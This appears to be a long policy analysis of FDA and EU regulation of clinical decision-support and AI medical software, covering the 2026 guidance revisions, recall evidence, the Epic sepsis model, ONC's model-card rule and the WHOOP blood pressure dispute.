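That July, Barbara Evans, a law professor at the University of Florida, filed a petition arguing that the guidance violated the First Amendment, according to BioWorld's *FDA's guidance for clinical decision support draws second request for withdrawal*. In her view, by restricting the information that doctors receive from software, FDA also restricts what they can tell their patients. *The Challenge of Regulating Clinical Decision Support Software After 21st Century Cures* (2018) had already noted that free-speech limits arguably kept some medical software outside FDA's reach even before the act.

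Senator Bill Cassidy complained in April 2024 that the guidance deviated from the act, according to Medmarc's *FDA Overhauls Guidance for Clinical Decision Support*. FDA denied both petitions on January 17, 2025, three days before the change of administration. Ropes & Gray's *The Biden Administration's Swan Song on Digital Health* (2025) summarizes FDA's reasons. FDA told the coalition that Congress's use of the plural "recommendations" supported requiring more than one. It told Evans that the output of such software is not protected speech, and that the guidance would survive constitutional review even if the output were protected.

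The argument from the plural "recommendations" is weak, because a program that gives one recommendation per patient still provides recommendations over a working day. Congress also used the singular in the same subsection of the U.S. Code to describe software that would otherwise be excluded. Before FDA brings such software back under device regulation, it must consider, among other factors, whether a professional can review the basis of the "treatment recommendation" the software provides.

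FDA has a better argument on urgency. The statute requires the software to enable independent review, and a doctor with ninety seconds to act on an alarm cannot review a set of clinical studies. But the statute does not mention time-critical decisions, as the coalition pointed out, and in 2022 FDA placed most of its reasoning about urgency under the recommendation criterion, where the statutory text supports it less.

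### The two versions of January 2026

FDA revised the guidance on January 6, 2026, less than a year after denying the petitions. Commissioner Marty Makary presented the revision as a way to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation" (Covington, *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance*, 2026). The table compares how FDA treats software that would otherwise meet the criteria.

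| Feature of the software | 2022 guidance | January 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| One specific recommendation | Device | Still a device, but FDA does not intend to enforce its rules if only one option is clinically appropriate |
| Risk score for a disease | Device | Several examples for which FDA does not intend to enforce its rules |
| Urgent decision | Device, mainly under the recommendation criterion | Device, mainly under the review criterion |
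| Information clinicians do not normally discuss | Likely device | Can be excluded if accepted sources support its relevance |

The coalition got most of what it wanted on single recommendations but almost nothing on urgency. Covington does not consider the revision a fundamental deregulatory shift, because FDA kept many of its existing policies.

The January 29 version makes one small correction to the January 6 version. Gonzalez and Newberger had noticed on January 8 that FDA had removed all but one of the references to time-critical decisions from its discussion of the recommendation criterion. FDA then deleted the remaining reference to match the earlier update. The deletion didn't change whether any example counts as a device, and the inconsistency remains in FDA's list of devices, which still describes several urgent programs as failing "Criterion 3 or 4". The correction doesn't help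 makers of urgent software, because failing the review criterion is enough to make the software a device.

### The cardiovascular example

FDA's example of software that predicts cardiovascular risk from a patient's weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test shows how the criteria and the new leniency work together. FDA does not apply the criteria to this software one by one, but most of that analysis follows from its definitions.

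The blood test measures BNP, a protein that rises when the heart is under strain. A single BNP result or blood pressure reading is not a pattern, so the program passes the first criterion. Doctors commonly use all four inputs, so it passes the second. It gives a specific risk prediction, which FDA still does not accept under the third. If the maker explains the prediction well enough to meet the fourth, the program fails only the third criterion, and FDA chooses not to enforce its device rules.

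Suppose the maker then adds data on genetic variants with no established relevance to the prediction. The program fails the second criterion because it no longer relies only on accepted medical information. It may also fail the first, since FDA treats sets of genetic variants as patterns. FDA is lenient only when software meets every requirement except the limit on single outputs, so the program becomes a device that FDA intends to oversee. The new data might make the prediction more accurate, but nobody outside the company would have established that.

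The maker could instead keep the original inputs but have the program predict an event in the next 24 hours. The doctor might then have to act before reviewing the basis for the prediction, so the program fails the fourth criterion and again loses FDA's leniency.

Gonzalez and Newberger point out that FDA does not specify how far ahead a program must predict. Another of FDA's examples is a program that estimates the risk of death 90 days and one year after a lung transplant, against which the agency does not intend to enforce its rules. But a maker whose program predicts heart trouble within two weeks still has to guess how FDA would treat it. The deciding factor should be how quickly the doctor has to respond, which may have little to do with how far ahead the program predicts.

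The phrase "clinically appropriate" is also vague, because FDA does not explain in its guidance how it will decide that only one option is appropriate. One of its lenient examples is a program that recommends a specific antibiotic based on symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotic use, although doctors can often choose among several suitable drugs. A risk score is not a treatment option, so it fits the stated condition poorly. Makers will probably rely more on the examples than on the rule.

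### Why enforcement discretion is weaker than exclusion

The maker of an excluded program has no device duties, because the program is not a device. A program under enforcement discretion is still a device, and its maker may be selling it without legally required clearance.

FDA states that its guidance binds neither the agency nor the public and gives nobody any rights. Greenberg Traurig's *FDA Updates Two Digital Health Final Guidance Documents* warns that FDA's position on single recommendations may change. Such a change can happen quickly, since FDA made the January 2026 revision without first inviting public comment.

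FDA could have given makers more security by deciding that a single recommendation meets the third criterion. Gonzalez and Newberger find it unclear why it did not, but note that enforcement discretion is easier to withdraw. Another likely reason is that FDA had just defended the opposite reading in its answer to the coalition, and discretion let it change the practical result without admitting its legal argument had been wrong.

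### Taking excluded software back, and products with mixed functions

If decision-support software meets all four criteria but proves dangerous, FDA can still bring it under device law by formal order. Section 520(o)(3) requires the agency to publish a proposed order with its evidence and reasons, then allow at least 30 days for public comment before issuing a final order. The same power covers electronic patient records and software that transfers or displays test results, but not administrative or wellness software.

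In deciding whether the software is dangerous enough to regulate as a device, FDA must consider how likely and how severe the harm would be if the software failed, how far it is meant to support a professional's judgment, who will use it, and whether a professional has a reasonable opportunity to review the basis for its recommendations. These factors resemble the 2019 draft's risk test. Congress made risk a ground for bringing excluded software back under device law rather than one of the four criteria.

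FDA does not appear to have used this power. Its *Report on Risks and Benefits to Health of Non-Device Software Functions* (2024) lists four guidance documents and one rule about the excluded software, but no order using it. This is weak evidence at best, because the list covers only documents that interpret the exclusion.

Evidence for an order would also be hard to collect. For the two years to July 2024, the report describes only three adverse event reports about excluded decision support. One program failed to give some drug-allergy warnings, another sent the wrong medication identifier, and a third did not warn that a scanned drug was the wrong release version. None of the reports described direct harm to a patient. Reading the criteria strictly was easier for FDA, since it could call a whole type of software a device without proving that any product was likely to hurt someone.

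Congress also preserved FDA's authority to regulate, without an order, software that meets the legal criteria for class III. Akin Gump's *The 21st Century Cures Medical Software Provisions* (2017) noted soon after the act became law that FDA retained several ways to apply device rules to exempted software.

Many products combine excluded functions with device functions. One package might remind doctors about cancer screening and also mark suspicious areas on scans. FDA can regulate the scan function but not the reminders. When it reviews the scan function, however, it may consider how the reminders affect that function. For instance, if the reminder function passed the wrong patient's details to the image analyzer, FDA could take that error into account. It could not require the maker to prove that the reminders themselves improve care.

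### Europe's Rule 11

The EU puts much more weight on the possible consequences of a decision. Rule 11 of its 2017 Medical Device Regulation applies to software that counts as a medical device under European law. If the software provides information for diagnostic or treatment decisions, it belongs in at least class IIa, so an independent certification body has to assess it before sale. It moves up to class IIb if those decisions could cause a serious deterioration in someone's health or a surgical intervention, and to class III if they could cause death or an irreversible deterioration in health.

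FDA's cardiovascular predictor would therefore be at least class IIa in Europe, with or without the genetic data. A shorter prediction period could raise its class but would not affect whether anyone reviewed it. The cancer program that FDA excludes from device law would probably be in class IIb or III, because a bad choice of chemotherapy can kill a patient. Neither better disclosure nor replacing a single answer with a list would take it below the threshold.

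Rule 11 covers dangerous software that the American criteria exempt, such as a well-documented program that ranks cancer drugs badly. It also requires outside review for much low-stakes software. A program that suggests a treatment for hay fever is at least class IIa because its information supports a treatment decision. The 2019 American draft would have spared some low-stakes programs of this kind from review, while keeping others under review when the patient was seriously ill.

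### Whether FDA was right to loosen the line

FDA had good reason to stop enforcing its rule against single recommendations. If a patient's symptoms and test results point to only one suitable treatment, adding two more options does not make the advice safer and may distract the doctor. Health Law Advisor's *Stranger Things* interprets the change as FDA recognizing that a professional still has to judge whether a single recommendation suits the patient. The blog belongs to Epstein Becker Green, the law firm that filed the coalition's petition, but the reasoning is sound because a doctor can check one explained recommendation as carefully as three.

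Supporters can also cite the benefits of decision support. In FDA's 2024 report, one tool cut orders for a bowel-infection test by 27.3% across 11 hospitals, and another was associated with 38% lower odds of high-dose opioid prescriptions than patient education was. Overall, FDA found more benefits than risks in the excluded software. But FDA then treated risk scores as devices, so these findings are poor evidence that makers can safely sell risk scores without review.

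Risk scores are the weakest part of the 2026 change. Gonzalez and Newberger think FDA's past oversight of low-risk software was at times too conservative, but they still worry about risk scores and likely diagnoses that nobody has properly validated. A doctor can see that a program used the right blood pressure and smoking history, but cannot tell from one patient whether a predicted risk of 8% should have been 20%. Checking that requires following many patients and comparing the predictions with what happened. FDA recommends that makers describe such studies, but under enforcement discretion it does not check them before the software goes on sale.

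FDA made the problem worse by skipping a comment period, which Health Law Advisor notes opponents could use against the changes. Cardiologists and statisticians might have told FDA which scores have enough published validation to go without review, and how much time a doctor needs to question one. FDA could still ask them, and could limit its leniency to scores whose makers publish a validation study in patients like those the software is meant for.

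## What device status adds, and what happens to software without it

FDA sorts devices into class I, II or III by risk, and a maker's duties, including what it has to prove before sale, depend mainly on the class. Device status can mean very little in practice, because when FDA exercises enforcement discretion, it expects neither an application nor registration (Bipartisan Policy Center, 2025).

### The routes to market

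Class I devices pose the least risk, and most are exempt from review before sale. Class II devices usually need a clearance called a 510(k). To get one, the maker must show that its product is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale, called the predicate. Both must have the same intended use. If their technology differs, the maker must also show that the difference raises no new kind of safety question and that its product is as safe and effective as the predicate.

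A 510(k) does not require a prospective study, which follows new patients while doctors use the software, though FDA can ask for clinical data. A company that wants to sell a program for marking possible wrist fractures on X-rays could instead do a retrospective study, which uses records of past patients. It could run the program on several hundred stored X-rays, check the marks against diagnoses that a panel of radiologists agreed on, and compare the results with those of an earlier fracture program.

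A new type of product has no predicate and so starts in class III, but if its risk is low or moderate, the maker can request De Novo classification. The maker must show that the rules for all devices, together with any special requirements FDA writes for the new type, give reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness. Once FDA grants the request, competitors can use the product as a predicate, so a single De Novo review can influence the evidence behind a series of later products.

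Class III devices generally need premarket approval. The maker must show that the device itself is safe and effective, normally with clinical studies. Comparing it with an older product is not enough.

| Route | Typical product | What the maker must show before sale | Entries on FDA's AI list, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exemption | Most class I types, some class II | Nothing to FDA | Not on the list |
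| 510(k) | Class II | Substantial equivalence to a predicate | 1,553 (96.2%) |
| De Novo | New type of low or moderate risk | Reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness under class I or II rules | 40 (2.5%) |
| Premarket approval | Class III | Reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness for that device | 21 (1.3%) |

The counts come from IntuitionLabs' *FDA AI Medical Device Authorization Pathways*. The total of 1,614 matches the one in The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* (2026), which reports that none of these devices uses generative AI or a large language model. The list is growing quickly. FDA Law Blog's *FDA’s Latest Lists for Digital Health Technologies* counted 1,247 entries in an earlier version, and FDA authorized 331 AI devices in 2025 (Lee and Youn, 2026, *Clinical Specialty Expansion of AI-Enabled and Machine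 Learning–Enabled Medical Devices*).

The list is an imperfect count of medical AI products. FDA finds most entries by looking for AI-related terms in the public summaries of its decisions, so it can miss a device whose summary doesn't mention AI. Exempt devices don't go through such a decision, so they have no summary to search. The list can also overstate the number of products because, as Lee and Youn note, an updated version with a new authorization gets its own entry.

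### Duties after sale

Most duties after sale apply to a device whichever route it took to market. The maker must register with FDA, list the product and run a quality system with procedures for controlling changes and handling complaints. If the maker learns that the device may have contributed to a death or serious injury, it generally has 30 days to tell FDA. It must also report a malfunction that would be likely to cause such harm if it happened again. A recall can mean removing the product, but for software it often means a correction such as a patch.

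The maker of an excluded program has none of these duties. If a hospital complains that the program missed an allergy, device law does not require the maker to tell FDA or warn its other customers. Device status therefore adds a public record of failures, which researchers can use even when the review before sale was light.

### How demanding the review is

FDA's refusal to exempt some radiology software from 510(k) review shows that the review can be demanding. Harrison.ai, a radiology AI company, had petitioned for the exemption. *Harrison.ai Submits FDA Petition to Increase US Access to Innovative Radiology AI* describes the company's proposal, under which the software would have stayed in class II and makers would have monitored it after sale and trained its users.

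Carey's *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments* reports that FDA denied the petition on April 1, 2026. FDA had reviewed every 510(k) it cleared over several years for one type of computer-aided detection or diagnosis software. It had put every one of those applications on hold, in each case partly because of problems with the performance testing or its results. Many of the companies already had an authorization for similar software. This is FDA's account of its own usefulness, and a hold may result from poor statistics in an application for a good program. Still, an exemption would have let companies sell those products without anyone outside raising the problems.

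The petition also argued that radiologists would readily notice a change that made the software less safe. FDA replied that a doctor examining a suspicious mark on a mammogram often needs a biopsy to tell whether the software is right. The same problem affects decision-support software that stays outside device law on the theory that a professional can check its advice.

Reviewers can examine test results closely without knowing whether the product helps patients. IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026) summarizes a study of 691 devices in which 1.6% cited data from randomized trials and fewer than 1% reported patient outcomes. Showing that a program finds fractures doesn't always require a randomized trial, but an accurate program can still fail to help patients if doctors ignore it or if it mostly finds what they would have found anyway.

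### What recalls show about cleared devices

In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) compared the evidence behind AI devices with their recalls. In November 2024 they searched FDA's recall database for all 950 AI devices the agency had cleared by then. They used FDA's public summaries to classify each device as having no reported clinical validation, a retrospective test or a prospective trial.

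Sixty devices (6.3%) had recalls. The researchers counted each pairing of a recall number with a device as one event, which gave 182 events. Diagnostic or measurement errors caused 109, and delays or loss of function caused 44. About 43% of the events came within a year of clearance, roughly double the share for all 510(k) devices. The reviews had apparently missed faults that surfaced soon after people began using the products, though 96.6% of devices had no recall in their first year.

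Devices with no reported validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7), after adjustment for company type, year of clearance and medical specialty. In *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Ren and Caiani (2026) found a similar association among 903 devices. They also estimated that devices with use-related problems had 3.33 times the hazard of a recall, but this estimate is uncertain, with a plausible range of 0.97 to 10.71.

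Neither study proves that more validation would have prevented the recalls. A company may leave a test out of its public summary, and a company that reports its tests carefully may be more careful in other ways. Lee and colleagues recommend either requiring prospective evaluation or issuing clearances that lapse unless the maker supplies confirming data. But among the recalled devices, those with no reported validation averaged 3.4 recalls, compared with 1.9 for those with retrospective tests and 2.0 for those with prospective trials. These figures support requiring some clinical test more than they support requiring a prospective one.

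Publicly traded companies made 53.2% of the devices but accounted for 91.8% of the recalls. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push these companies to launch too early. Another explanation is that large companies sell to more hospitals, so more people could find a fault. The analysis did not adjust for the number of units in use. The number of recalls also depends partly on how hard people look for problems, so a low recall rate is reassuring only if somebody would have noticed a failure. Software outside device law has no recall rate.

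### The Epic sepsis model

A sepsis predictor from Epic Systems, a leading American supplier of electronic health records, became the best-known case of widely used software that FDA had not reviewed. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and patients do better if they get antibiotics early. Epic built the model on about 405,000 patient encounters from three health systems. The model calculated a risk score every 15 minutes from data already in the record, and hospitals could set it to alert staff when the score passed a level they chose. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it while FDA's interpretation of the 2016 exclusion was still in draft.

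*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, *JAMA Internal Medicine*, 2021) reports an independent test covering 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan's hospital between December 2018 and October 2019. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of those stays, or about 7%. The researchers counted only scores from before sepsis began, since a later alert would be useless as a warning.

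Researchers measured how well Epic's sepsis model separated patients who developed sepsis from those who did not. Given one random patient from each group, a perfect model would always give the higher score to the one who developed sepsis, and random scoring would do so half the time. Epic's model did so 63% of the time. Epic had told customers to expect between 76% and 83%.

At an alert level within the range Epic recommended, the model caught 843 of the 2,552 sepsis cases, a sensitivity of 33%. It generated alerts in 6,971 stays, or 18% of all stays, and about one in eight of the patients flagged had sepsis. Doctors had already recognized most of the cases it caught. Only 183 of the flagged patients had sepsis and had not received timely antibiotics. A hospital would have had to respond to alerts in about 38 stays for each patient whose treatment an alert might have improved.

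Epic objected that the researchers had not tuned the model as a hospital would before using it. Tuning the alert level can change the balance between missed cases and false alarms, but it does not change how well the scores rank patients, so it cannot explain the 63%. The result came from one hospital, and the model may have worked better elsewhere.

The gap more likely comes from how Epic defined success. Its developers identified sepsis largely from billing codes, and the model used some signs that doctors were already treating an infection. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues tested this at the same hospital in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (2024). The model ranked patients correctly 87% of the time when they counted scores from the whole stay, but only 62% of the time when they counted scores only up to the point where patients met the criteria for sepsis.

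An FDA review might not have caught the problem. If Epic had submitted a retrospective test that used its own definition of sepsis, the figures would have looked respectable. To find the problem, a reviewer would have had to question that definition and the timing of the scores. FDA's record with radiology software suggests that its staff do ask about testing methods, so a review would at least have given someone outside Epic the chance to raise these questions before hundreds of hospitals adopted the model.

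Epic overhauled the model in 2022, as Casey Ross reported for the health news site STAT. The company adopted a more widely accepted definition of when sepsis begins and recommended that hospitals train the model on their own patients' data before using it. The 2021 figures therefore describe an old version and should not be used to judge Epic's current product.

FDA has also begun to authorize sepsis software. In April 2024 it granted De Novo classification to Prenosis's tool, which combines blood tests with other patient data. This created a class II device type that later products can use as a predicate. Two years later FDA cleared Bayesian Health's program, which grew out of a system called TREWS. Adams, Henry and colleagues (2022) studied TREWS at five hospitals. Among patients with sepsis whom it flagged before treatment, mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when a clinician confirmed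 the alert within three hours. The study was not randomized, so the difference may partly reflect which patients got a quick response. But it measured survival, which few AI device makers report.

### The transparency rule that ends in December 2026

Epic's model received some oversight without FDA review, because researchers at an organization that used it found the problem. To make such checks easier, ONC, the federal health IT office, revised its certification rules for electronic health records to cover predictive tools (ONC, 2024). Certification is voluntary, but hospitals rely on certified software to take part in Medicare's data-sharing programs, so the main suppliers had a strong reason to comply.

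Since January 2025, a supplier that offers a predictive tool as part of certified software has had to make 31 facts about the tool available to users. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) explains that these facts include who paid for the tool, what data its developers trained it on, how they validated it and how well it performs. The California Attorney General (2026) compared these disclosures, often called model cards, to a nutrition label. The supplier also has to manage the tool's risks.

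This duty depends on whether the tool comes with certified software, as Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026) describes. FDA's definition of a device has little to do with it. A sepsis score from the supplier of a hospital's records system is covered even if it is not a device, but the same score from a start-up that sells directly to the hospital may not be.

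ONC is now removing both the disclosure and the risk-management duties. Its final rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), appeared on October 28, and GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services* gives December 28 as the main effective date. The rule also drops 14 of the program's 60 certification criteria (Vaidya, 2026, *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*). The government expects the whole rule to save $1.55 billion, but it is unclear from that figure how much the model cards cost.

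Nonalgorithmic reports that ONC had three reasons for ending the duties: clinicians rarely opened the model cards, compliance costs discouraged investment, and the safety of algorithms was a matter for FDA and the federal nondiscrimination rule. The first is probably true, but clinicians were never the most useful readers. A large majority of the public comments opposed the removal, and some pointed out that the cards are really read by hospital governance, purchasing and safety teams. Before buying a sepsis model, such a team could have asked how the developer defined sepsis and whether anyone else had tested the model.

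ONC cannot rely on FDA to oversee software that Congress excluded from FDA's authority. The nondiscrimination rule covers such software, but it requires hospitals to look for discrimination, not to check accuracy. An alarm that missed two-thirds of sepsis cases in every group of patients could comply. Nonalgorithmic calls this rule the only federal minimum standard left for many tools. That slightly overstates the change, because makers that want to stay outside device law must still let professionals review the basis for a recommendation. Much of what FDA suggests these makers disclose overlaps with the model card, though FDA does not check the disclosures before sale.

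The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) proposed keeping the disclosures and making them machine-readable, as part of continuous monitoring. This would have been a better answer than repeal to the complaint that nobody reads the cards, because a hospital's computers could compare the performance a supplier promised with what the tool achieved each month, without a doctor having to read anything.

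### Hospitals as reviewers

Without the rule, a hospital that wants this information has to ask for it in the purchase contract. It can also test the software on its own patients, which matters because a model that works in one hospital may fail in another where staff record symptoms differently or patients are sicker.

*Current Use And Evaluation Of Artificial Intelligence And Predictive Models In US Hospitals* (Nong, Adler-Milstein and colleagues, 2025) analyzed survey answers from 2,425 hospitals for 2023. About 65% used predictive models, and 79% of those got models from the supplier of their health record system. Of the hospitals that used models, 61% had tested models for accuracy on their own data and 44% had tested them for bias. Local testing was more common in hospitals with higher operating margins and in those belonging to a larger health system.

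Testing may have become more common since. In ONC's survey for 2024, about four in five hospitals with predictive AI reported evaluating it for accuracy. These are hospitals' own reports, and an evaluation could be anything from a careful study like Michigan's to a meeting to review the supplier's slides. The uneven results in the 2023 survey are more worrying than the average, because a small hospital with no data scientists gets the same software as a university hospital but is less likely to discover that it doesn't work.

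Hospitals can learn a good deal from simple records of how often staff overrule a tool. One example comes from Medicare's pilot of AI-assisted prior authorization, in which software helps decide whether to approve a treatment in advance. According to Nonalgorithmic, the AI approved 62% of requests in Texas, and the figure rose to 84% after clinicians reviewed them, so the reviewers approved more than half of the requests that the AI had not. A hospital that kept similar records of dismissed alarms and missed cases could find a failing model without a research project.

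### Liability after harm

The courts provide another check, which does not depend on device status. *Leveraging law and ethics to promote safe and reliable AI/ML in healthcare* (Drabiak, 2022) describes how an error can lead to a malpractice claim against a doctor, a corporate liability claim against a hospital or a product liability claim against a developer. The prospect of paying damages gives all three some reason to test the software.

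When decision-support software contributes to a patient's harm, the doctor is usually the easiest party to sue. In *Where Does Responsibility Lie?*, Prictor (2022) works through a hypothetical case under Australian law. A program fails to recognize that a heart patient already takes a drug that acts as a beta blocker, and recommends starting a beta blocker. The doctor follows the advice, and the patient dies of an overdose. Prictor concludes that a court would probably find the doctor negligent for not checking the medication record, while the family would find it harder to show that the software company owed the patient a duty of care. American law differs in detail, but decision-support software everywhere leaves the final decision to a professional. The software company may therefore face less legal pressure than the doctor, even though it could fix the error for every customer.

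More federal review can reduce a maker's liability. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court blocked most state-law claims against makers of devices with premarket approval, reasoning that FDA had already set the safety requirements. Makers of 510(k) devices generally do not have this protection, and makers of non-device software have no device approval to invoke. In principle, patients can therefore sue more easily over products that FDA has reviewed less.

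But someone has to suspect the software before anyone can sue over it. When a sepsis alarm fails to go off, the medical record shows only that the patient got antibiotics late. The family may blame the nurse or the infection and never learn that the hospital had software meant to give a warning.

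## How products are worded and designed to stay below the medical threshold

A company can avoid the duties that apply to medical devices by changing its product, or only the product's description, so that it no longer meets the definition of a device. Much of this is legitimate. Congress wanted to encourage software that lets doctors check the reasons for its advice, so a company that adds an explanation to escape regulation has done what Congress intended. But a company is gaming the definition if its change leaves the product as risky as before.

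Companies can keep a product below the medical threshold by rewording its intended use, making a wellness claim, choosing different inputs, changing the form of the output, or splitting the product into separate functions. Each of these changes can be a way to game the rule, but it can also make the product safer or turn it into one that the rule is meant to exclude.

| Route (all examples invented) | Gaming | Redesign that lowers risk | Product the rule means to leave out |
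|---|---|---|---|
| Wording | A company relabels a diagnostic program "educational", but its sales staff still offer it for diagnosis | A company that tested its program only on adults makes the software reject children's records | A medical encyclopedia |
| Wellness claim | A fitness band turns a heart disease warning into a "readiness score" from the same calculation | A band replaces noisy single readings with monthly averages | A step counter |
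| Inputs | A clerk copies a bedside monitor's readings into the record every few minutes so that the program need not connect to the monitor | A company drops a genetic input that nobody has validated | A program that uses a yearly cholesterol result |
| Form of output | A program adds two options that no doctor would choose | A program shows real alternatives with the evidence for each | A list of vaccinations that are due |
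| Splitting | A company sells one diagnostic process as two products so that neither seems to make the diagnosis | A company separates billing from dosing so that a billing update cannot change a dose | An appointment reminder in the same app as a scan reader |

### Intended use and disclaimers

Rewording a product's description is the easiest way to stay below the threshold because the code, output and users can stay the same. A single word can affect whether FDA regulates a program, as one of its examples of decision support shows. FDA does not intend to enforce device rules against a program that assigns patients with chronic low back pain to one course of care, such as conservative treatment or referral to a surgeon. It does intend to regulate a program that does the same for acute back pain after an injury, because those patients may need immediate treatment.

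A company could write "chronic" on the label of a program that handles patients with chronic conditions and patients with recent injuries in the same way. The label makes the product safer only if it keeps patients with recent injuries away from the program. A regulator could test this by entering the record of someone who fell off a ladder yesterday and checking whether the program still gives a recommendation.

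A disclaimer such as "Not for medical use" lowers the risk if people follow it, but otherwise it changes only the company's legal position. In its dispute with WHOOP, which makes screenless fitness bands, FDA judged the product by its advertising, its design and how customers used it, despite the disclaimers.

### The WHOOP blood pressure case

In May 2025 WHOOP announced Blood Pressure Insights, a feature that estimates users' blood pressure each morning. The user first calibrates the band with an ordinary blood pressure cuff. The band then estimates blood pressure from heart rate, variation between heartbeats and blood flow during sleep. WHOOP trained the model on more than 32,000 nights of sleep from over 11,000 members and says it validated the results against clinical readings.

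The FDA met with WHOOP twice that month. The company replied in June that it did not intend the feature for diagnosis or treatment. It also cited another exclusion in the 2016 act, for software that encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to disease.

FDA's *WHOOP, Inc* (2025), a warning letter dated July 14, rejected both points. FDA argued that a blood pressure estimate is "inherently associated" with the diagnosis of high or low blood pressure, so a product designed to provide one is intended for diagnosis whatever its label says. The agency had already cleared other blood pressure monitors as devices even though their labels did not mention diagnosing either condition.

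FDA also pointed to how WHOOP presented the feature. The company's website promised "medical-grade" insights, and the app showed each reading on a green, yellow and orange gauge. The disclaimers did not change FDA's mind, because it had evidence that some people were using the feature to monitor their hypertension.

The letter also argued that a falsely low reading is risky. High blood pressure often has no symptoms, so the user may have no other warning. If a doctor then measures a high value, the doctor and the user may both attribute it to nerves at the clinic. The patient could go without treatment and later have a stroke or heart attack.

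Gonzalez, Petrikovsky and Newberger (2025) noted in *Blood Pressure Rising* that the letter came less than a month after Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. told a House committee that he would like all Americans to use wearables. Kennedy's department includes the FDA.

In August, WHOOP refused to switch off its blood pressure feature, according to Bloomberg Law's *Whoop Refuses to Pull Blood Pressure Tool After FDA Warning* (2025). In *We Stand By Our Blood Pressure Insights Feature*, the company compares the feature to the heart rate and breathing rate tracking that many wearables already offer, and points to disclaimers that members see during setup and in the app.

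#### The 2026 wellness guidance

FDA changed its position on January 6, 2026, the day it also loosened its policy on decision support. Under FDA's *General Wellness* (2026), a product that estimates blood pressure, blood glucose or similar measurements can count as a wellness product if it meets these conditions:

- It does not pierce the skin, and nobody implants it.
- Its technology poses no safety risk that would need specific regulatory controls.
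- Its maker does not intend it for diagnosing, preventing or treating disease.
- Its maker does not intend it to replace an authorized device.
- It does not prompt or guide specific medical action.
- If it shows values that resemble clinical ones, someone has validated them. The maker's own testing can be enough.

The maker may not claim "medical grade" accuracy or refer to diagnostic thresholds. The product may suggest that seeing a health professional could help, but it may not name a disease or call the reading abnormal. FDA's examples of acceptable products include a wrist-worn band that reports sleep, pulse and blood pressure, much like WHOOP's. A glucose monitor with tiny needles does not qualify, even if its label tells diabetics not to use it, because it pierces the skin.

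Covington's *FDA Issues Revised Guidance on General Wellness Products* (2026) describes the new policy as a departure from the warning letter. The dispute formally ended with *WHOOP, Inc* (2026), a letter dated June 17. FDA said in it that it did not intend to enforce device rules against the feature "as modified". The letter does not cover other products or later changes to the feature.

The modifications were small. WHOOP told the news site Healthcare Dive that it had moved the boundaries on the gauge so the feature would not seem to classify blood pressure clinically. In Fierce Biotech's *FDA drops blood pressure device enforcement against Whoop*, the company calls the changes "purely visual" and says they do not interfere with the feature's benefits.

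#### Did WHOOP game the line, or had FDA drawn it badly?

FDA's theory of inherent association was too broad. In *WHOOP, There It Is*, Karow (2026), a medical technology consultant, objects that it would make bathroom scales medical devices, since weight is just as closely associated with the diagnosis of obesity. Karow also points out that other fitness wearables use color-coded displays. Gonzalez and Newberger write that FDA invented the concept "out of nowhere".

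These objections do not answer FDA's argument about risk. A regulator could accept that scales are harmless and still worry about a blood pressure estimate that wrongly reassures someone with hypertension.

WHOOP's marketing is the best evidence of gaming. The company told FDA that its blood pressure feature was for wellness while telling customers that the feature's insights were medical-grade. Karow adds that WHOOP sold the feature only in its most expensive subscription, alongside features that FDA had cleared as medical devices. Customers could reasonably have concluded that FDA had cleared the blood pressure feature too.

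But WHOOP told FDA openly what the feature did and argued that the law excluded it. If that argument was wrong, WHOOP was ignoring the rule more than gaming it. The visual changes might have counted as gaming if the company had made them to get around the old rule, but by the time FDA accepted them, the agency had rewritten its policy to leave such products alone.

FDA set the medical threshold badly both times. In 2025 it relied on a theory that could cover almost any body measurement, and in 2026 it dropped the theory without explaining why it was no longer worried about falsely low readings. Under the new guidance, makers should still consider whether FDA actively regulates products of the same type. FDA had used that test against WHOOP, and it still regulates blood pressure monitors.

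Only the validation condition directly addresses the accuracy of the estimate, but FDA does not check the maker's evidence before sale. The limits on notifications could make the product less safe. Gonzalez and Newberger expect confusion if an app suggests seeing a doctor but cannot say that the reading is abnormal. FDA could have asked makers to publish their accuracy in people with hypertension and to tell users plainly when a reading is dangerously high.

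### Choosing the inputs

A company can also keep its program from counting as a medical device by replacing the data that make it one, and the program can still give the same kind of advice to the same doctors. The FDA does not intend to enforce its rules against a program that drafts a treatment plan for cognitive impairment from the patient's diagnosis, age, sex, other illnesses and preferences. If the program also analyzes brain scans, the FDA intends to regulate it.

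Leaving out the scans might make the program safer, because an unreliable image analyzer could no longer mislead the doctor. But it might also remove the most useful evidence about the patient, and the company would then avoid oversight by selling a less accurate program. A regulator could find out by asking for the error rates of both versions, but a company has no duty to produce them if its program is not a device.

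The rule is meant to allow some substitutions. For example, FDA treats a written summary of what cleared image software found as ordinary medical information, so another program can base its advice on that summary without analyzing the image. FDA has already reviewed the software that analyzed the image.

The hand-copied monitor readings in the table are different because the program still depends on a stream of measurements. Having a clerk copy them only introduces typing errors. FDA's definition of a pattern covers repeated measurements, so the copying should not keep the program below the medical threshold. But to notice it, a regulator would have to trace each number to its origin and check how often it changes.

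### Artificial lists

FDA's 2022 rule against single recommendations gave companies a reason to change the form of their output without making it safer. The law firm Frier Levitt reports that critics often accused FDA of forcing developers to add artificial choices to their tools when clinical guidelines pointed to a single best option.

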